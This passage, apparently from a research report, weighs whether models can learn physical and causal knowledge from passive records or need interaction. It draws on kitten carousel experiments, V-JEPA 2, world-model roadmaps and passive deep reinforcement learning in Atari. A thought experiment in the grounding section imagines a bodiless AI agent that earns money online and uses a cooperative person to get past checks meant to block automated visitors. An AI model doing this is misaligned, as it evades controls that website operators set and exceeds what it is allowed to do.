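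Some of their evidence also suggests that animals do not learn everything by acting. Rats have brain cells that fire at regularly spaced points as the animal moves around. This activity can appear before the rat has any experience of navigating, and movement then aligns it with the surroundings. In another study, researchers held a tiny worm in place and recorded 109 of its neurons. Their activity still went through the patterns for crawling forwards, reversing and turning. In this report's terms, evolution has given these animals an inductive bias that suits their world. Evolution could itself be called a very long period of interaction, but the individual worm did not have to repeat it.

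The same kind of grid activity appears when people reason about how competent and popular fictional characters are. Pezzulo and colleagues take this as a sign that abstract thought reuses circuits that evolved for moving around. That may be right, but competence and popularity are not physical dimensions, so the participants had to learn this "map" without moving through it.

Animals can cope with situations that evolution never prepared them for. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes tadpoles whose eyes researchers had transplanted to their tails. The optic nerves reached the spinal cord instead of the brain, yet the tadpoles could still learn from what they saw. The result doesn't show whether this generalisation came from the tadpoles' inherited nervous system or their own experience of swimming, because they had both.

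Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) claim in *Shared worlds, shared minds* that a system which cannot experiment or interact cannot go beyond its training data. They cite Silver and Sutton's view that human data limit what a system can achieve. The general claim that interaction is necessary is too strong, because Abreu and colleagues' passive models answered some questions that no single source in their corpus could have answered. Pezzulo and colleagues also allow that agency might be unnecessary if a dataset were large and varied enough to cover every relevant situation. Their disagreement with people who want to scale up passive training is therefore partly about whether anyone can collect such a dataset.

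### Two kittens on a carousel

In the best-known experiment on this question, from 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked, and the carousel carried the other along with it, so both saw much the same things move past in the same way. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", a glass surface with a shallow drop under one side and a deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked avoided the deep side, while those that had been carried showed no sign of telling the two sides apart.

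*A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) uses this experiment to argue that AI systems should learn by interacting with their surroundings. Its description of the experiment doesn't mention that other researchers had trouble repeating it.

In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passenger kittens had simply paid less attention. In their experiment, some kittens, unable to walk around, watched toy racing cars on a track. Others sat in a go-cart that moved when they lifted their heads. Both groups learned to tell the deep side from the shallow side, while kittens that had spent a similar time in the light with little to attend to did not. The go-cart kittens controlled their own movement, so they hardly count as passive, but the kittens watching the cars controlled only where they looked.

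The results of a 1970 follow-up by Hein and colleagues are harder to explain by inattention. Each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while being carried, and later passed the test only with the eye it had used while walking. A kitten that was generally sleepy or timid should have failed with both eyes. But the kittens may still have paid less attention while being carried, which would have affected only the eye they used then.

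Held also tested people who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. In his experiments, people adapted if they moved their own hand but not if an experimenter moved it for them. Some later studies found the same difference and others did not, and a few found that people could adapt without moving at all. The psychologist Irving Rock concluded in 1966 that movement matters only because it lets people register certain kinds of information. By the late 1970s, most researchers seem to have agreed that moving oneself helps people adapt but isn't essential.

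Even if Held and Hein's original result is sound, it is weaker evidence about records than it seems. The carousel matched what the two kittens saw, but the walking kitten also received signals from its legs and a copy of its own muscle commands. The passenger had something like a film of the walk, without these signals. Engineers can easily give a robot a recording of another robot's motor commands, which nobody can do with a kitten's muscle commands.

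### A million hours of video and 62 hours of robots

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta did roughly this in two stages. They first trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video. The model had to predict a compressed description of hidden parts of each clip rather than each pixel, so it could ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves. The videos came with no record of muscle or motor commands.

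The researchers then used under 62 hours of recordings from robot arms that people operated by remote control. These recordings included the arms' movements, so the model could learn how each movement changes the scene. Less than one hour in 16,000 of the total came from robots. The model learned passively in both stages, but in the second it learned from recorded interventions.

In use, the robot receives a picture of the goal. The program tries many short sequences of movements inside the model and chooses the one whose predicted result is closest to that picture. The robot makes the first movement, takes a new picture and plans again, so it does interact with the world at this stage.

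The researchers tested the model in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. Without further training, the robot moved a cup to the right place in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. The objects were also new, but the arm was the same type as in the recordings. People also had to supply pictures of intermediate steps for these longer tasks.

The model has to work out from the camera image which direction the arm will move when it receives a command. If the base of the arm is out of view, the image may not contain enough information, and the predictions go wrong. The researchers tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked. A single test movement would show which way the arm goes, which no amount of internet video could. But the robot wouldn't have to choose that movement itself, because a person could move the arm once and give the model the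 recording.

The success rates do not show how much the video contributed. Measuring that would require training the same planner on the robot recordings alone. If its success rate stayed low however many hours of robot data were added, the video would be supplying something the recordings lacked. If it eventually caught up, the video would be supplying the same knowledge and reducing the amount of robot data needed.

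### How much physics is in internet video?

The Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory argues in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) that most physical understanding will have to come from the internet. According to the team, the variety of physical experience in a system's training data limits how well it can generalise in the physical world, and only the internet offers enough variety, because no foreseeable number of robots could produce recordings on the same scale. Ordinary videos show that objects continue to exist when hidden, that solid things keep their shape and that one event leads to another. The team proposes starting with web video, then filtering it and adding synthetic data, and finishing with a small set of recordings from real robots.

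The point about scale is convincing, but the claim about a ceiling is less so. The team says that architecture affects only how efficiently a model approaches the ceiling, and cites the Chinchilla paper, but that paper's formula has no term for variety. Ziyin and colleagues' networks are a direct counterexample, since only the one with a periodic activation function continued the sine wave. A model trained on video also may not learn the physics that the video shows. Models trained on simulated clips of simple mechanics failed at speeds outside the training range.

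Some physical facts hardly appear in video. A film of someone lifting a sealed carton may show strain in the person's arms, but it doesn't give the force, and a film of a carton on a shelf shows even less. A robot with a force sensor receives a signal that the camera lacks, though a log from the sensor would preserve that signal for any later learner.

The team accepts that its approach is limited because the most important events, such as rare and dangerous faults, may never appear in a fixed corpus. The model therefore has to adapt to the particular machine during use. New measurements, like those a weather model receives, would often be enough. But suppose a pump has one of two faults that produce the same vibration at normal speed and different vibrations at high speed. Measurements at normal speed can't show which fault it has, so someone has to increase the speed, though that could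 be an engineer rather than the model.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, take a position between the two camps. They define grounding as whatever ties symbols consistently to things outside the symbols, and embodiment as presence in physical space. A program that edits files and checks whether the edits worked is grounded in this sense but has no body.

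They define intelligence as having four properties and ask what each one needs:

| Property | Needs grounding? | Needs a body? |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Yes, because something must make one state better than another | No |
| Prediction | No, as language models show | No |
| Understanding causes | Yes, along with interaction | No |
| Learning from experience | Yes, to tell success from failure | No |

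The argument is purely conceptual, and Ma and Narayanan say that other definitions could lead to other conclusions. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as embodied. Paolo and colleagues count a network router that learns from its traffic as embodied, while under Ma and Narayanan's definition it would be a grounded program without a body. Both sides could agree that the router learns by interacting.

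One thought experiment imagines a language model that has to earn money online. It writes its own tools, sells small pieces of software and compares how much each activity earns. It doesn't need a robot arm for any of this. The agent has no body, but it can act through a cooperative person who carries out its requests, including transferring money and getting past checks meant to block automated visitors.

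The row on causes is the most relevant to generalisation. Ma and Narayanan write that a program without interaction could predict patterns of symbols but not generalise beyond its training data. The evidence supports this only with qualifications. Othello-GPT handled an opening that was missing from its training games, and Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned from recordings how to experiment, although it still had to intervene in each new system.

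They also concede that physical intuition may require a body, but argue that intelligence does not require physical intuition. This defends their thesis but does not help answer whether a model can learn about fragile cups from records.

### Separating the signal from the choice

A better-controlled version of the carousel experiment, using robots, could settle much of this. One robot would explore a set of objects, choosing its own actions. Other copies of the same model would learn from different records. All of them would then handle objects that none had encountered before.

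| Comparison | What a difference would suggest |
|---|---|
| Video of the first robot against its full log, with motor commands and touch | Video lacks a kind of information that the log has |
| The full log against the robot that produced it | The learner benefits from acting itself, even with the same evidence |
| A log of actions that people chose against the first robot's own log | Choosing one's own actions produces better data |

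Researchers making the last comparison would also need to keep adding data. If a robot trained on the log of people's actions eventually became as good as the one that chose its own, choosing would only have reduced the amount of data needed. If its performance levelled off at a lower standard, people were probably failing to collect something the robot needed.

The two learners in the middle row have the same information about the objects, because the log contains every observation that the first robot made. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) ran this comparison with Atari games in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, modelling it on Held and Hein's experiment with kittens. One network played and learned from the results. A second network, which differed only in its random starting weights, trained on the same data in the same order. When the second network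 was then allowed to play, it usually did much worse than the first.

The records contained everything the active network had seen. The passive network probably did worse because each network makes its own mistakes. If the active network overrates a move, it will play that move, lose points and correct the error. If the passive network overrates a different move that the active network rarely plays, the data contain little to correct it. More varied data would help, but collecting data aimed at the passive network's mistakes would require guessing what they are or letting it play, as Ross and colleagues do in DAgger.
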